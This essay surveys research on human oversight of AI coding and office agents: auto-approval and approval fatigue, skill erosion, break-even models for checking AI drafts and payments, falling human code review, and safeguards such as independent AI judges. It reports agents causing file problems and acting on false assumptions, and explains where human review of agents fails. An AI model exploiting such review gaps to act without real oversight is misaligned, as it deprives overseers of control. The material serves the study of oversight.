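Many users no longer review requests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

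An agent's developers would be wrong to treat repeated approvals as informed consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not trust the agent any more than before. It suggests that each approval request show whether the action can be reversed.

The same people object more often when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't measure how well they catch dangerous errors, because people can also reject a plan for its style. Interrupting people less often may likewise help them pay attention to the requests that remain. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has also replaced most requests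 with an automated check, and only about 7% of chats in that mode now interrupt the user.

### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. Users hand over the work that kept their skills fresh, and instead have to follow a long, fast-moving record of the agent's actions. They start to judge the result by convenient signs, such as fluent writing or passing tests. Newcomers may never acquire the skills. Developers may worsen the problem by training the agent on users' approvals, because careless approvals reward work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is correct.

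Most of this extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators and pilots. The last step is new, because autopilots didn't learn from their pilots' inattention.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. The third is that well-aligned AI won't need supervision. They respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. Training on human ratings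 can't be relied on to produce such AI either, if tired raters prefer confident, agreeable answers.

The reply about tools is the least complete. It is a valid objection to explanations, which still need an attentive reader, but not to a check that automatically blocks a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, as a supplement to human review.

The evidence for lost skill is suggestive. Their paper draws on studies of other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own experience, and early work that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It reports no experiment of its own. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". The experiment gives mixed support. Skilled programmers caught more defects, so losing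 skill would matter, but participants who often delegated long tasks to AI did no worse than those who seldom did. A single session with 36 people couldn't detect a slow decline. To find one, researchers would have to test the same programmers without AI over several years.

Some of the proposed remedies are simple enough to try before that evidence arrives. Staff can regularly do part of the work without AI, and can write down their own answer before seeing the agent's. A company can also plant errors to test whether staff catch them, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. This is much easier than testing drivers, because a fake request to delete a database can't hurt anyone.

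### When a check costs more than it saves

Someone who skips a check may be making a reasonable choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes a brief, drafted by an AI, that contains nine figures from company accounts. Checking each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client costs 600 minutes to put right. If a share *q* of drafts contains an error and a full check always finds it, checking every draft pays only when

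*q × 600 > 27, so q > 27/600 = 4.5%*

At an error rate of 2%, checking 100 drafts takes 2,700 minutes and prevents two errors, which would have taken 1,200 minutes to deal with. Sending the drafts out unchecked and handling the complaints takes less time.

Real reviewers miss some errors, which raises the threshold. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, checking is worthwhile when *q* is above 27/(600 × *d*). For a reviewer who catches 39%, as the programmers did, the threshold is 11.4%. People who suspect that their checks find little therefore have a sound reason to skip them.

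A larger loss has the opposite effect. The last column of the table shows how many drafts a company must audit without finding an error before it can say with 95% confidence that skipping the check is cheaper. These numbers come from applying the rule of three to the threshold for a perfect check.

| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold if the check finds everything | Threshold if it finds 39% | Clean drafts needed to justify skipping |
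| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 minutes | 4.5% | 11.4% | 67 |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.45% | 1.1% | 670 |
| 60,000 minutes | 0.045% | 0.11% | 6,700 |

The audits take about 30 hours for the first row, which a busy office might recover within weeks, and about 3,000 hours for the last. If the loss is irreversible, such as a leak of medical records, there may be no sensible number for the first column. A company should then check every action that could cause such a loss, or not let the agent take it.

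Lijo also works out what happens if the reviewer can stop at any time. Suppose it takes five minutes of looking, on average, to find an error that is there, so that the chance of still having missed it after *V* minutes is *e^(−V/5)*. An error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs 600 if it escapes, so finding it saves 590. One more minute of looking finds about a fifth of the errors that remain. That minute is worth spending as long as the share of drafts with an undetected error is above

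*5/590 ≈ 0.85%*

This stopping point doesn't depend on how good the agent is. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should look for about 12 minutes and will miss 8.5% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer should look for less than a minute and will miss 85%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Until the agent's error rate drops below 0.85%, improving it saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable, because the reviewer misses a proportionally larger share of the errors. This happens in the model even though the reviewer is never bored or complacent.

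The calculation goes wrong if reviewers overestimate the agent. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, the model let a wrong figure through in nine of 40 briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. This is weak evidence about people, since the reviewer was an AI with the time penalties written into its instructions.

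There is some evidence from people, however. In an earlier experiment that Lijo reanalyzed, management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer and the average time was 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it, 60% got the right answer and the average was 26.2 minutes. Using GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about 25 wrong answers per 100 tasks. It was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and few clients would consider a wrong answer that minor.

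### What happened when a company doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly.

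Human review did not keep up.

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes the company made had roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer handled twice as many changes as before and approved more of them without comment.

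Reverts are a poor measure of silent defects, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. The faulty discount that affects one order in 500 could stay in the code for months. The lost reviews were therefore not necessarily a waste of time, though perhaps some were, or perhaps the AI reviewers made up for them. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. They take all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage. The company was also an unusually favorable place to try this, because it had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools.

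Elsewhere, AI-written code gets somewhat less human review than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The decline in review there seems to have come from the number of changes rather than from special trust in AI.

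### Spending attention on what nobody can undo

In practice, human reviewers should focus on irreversible actions, such as publishing customer data or sending money that the company can't get back, and rely on tests, logs and undo for the rest. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and two are irreversible, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of those two, whereas reviewing all 200 as carefully would take about 33 hours.

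A break-even calculation can show which payments are worth reviewing. Suppose reviewing a payment costs $5, the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of these errors. Review then pays for itself if a mistake would lose more than about $8,300. If the bank can usually recover 90% of the money, only payments above about $83,000 are worth reviewing.

People can also help a lot at the start of a task. Wang and colleagues found that most of their 95 failed runs went wrong early, and they had Claude judge which safeguards could have addressed each error.

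| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
| --- | --- |
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A task description that fixes the goal and limits in advance | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against its environment | 43% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

The percentages are informed guesses, but they suggest that people should not rely on tests and undo alone. Restoring an agent's earlier state would usually not have been enough either. A person who spends ten minutes agreeing on the goal, the limits and the plan may prevent more errors than one who spends all afternoon approving commands.

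Detecting a problem isn't enough, either. A deviation was flagged in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the underlying error. Typically the agent changed its next step but kept the same false assumption. Anyone who stops an agent should therefore correct that assumption before telling the agent to try again.

An independent judge can be another AI system, or several. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would probably also increase when several reviewers are combined. If code review is similar, a human reviewer might do more good by asking what is missing, such as a rule for refunds, than by rereading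 the code.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on knowing which actions are irreversible, and that isn't always obvious. A script can include a deletion that is easy to miss, and a sandbox can turn out to be connected to the internet. If the company mistakenly classes an irreversible action as reversible, nobody will review it.

Undoing an error also depends on somebody noticing it, as with the miscalculated discount, and small losses can add up unnoticed. If an agent overpays every supplier by $20, no single error will reach a threshold of $8,300, so the company needs to check totals and random samples as well as individual payments.

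Some agents take irreversible actions all day. A customer-service agent, for example, may send thousands of emails. Asking a person to approve each one would bring back approval fatigue. The company could instead delay the emails, limit what the agent may promise, or have a second system check them, and accept that some errors will get through.

A reviewer with only two requests a day can still get used to saying yes. If the agent is wrong in one of every 1,000 irreversible actions, that reviewer will see a real error about once every two years. The reviewer will have time to check each request but little reason to expect a problem, so the company should keep planting fake errors and counting how many the reviewer approves.
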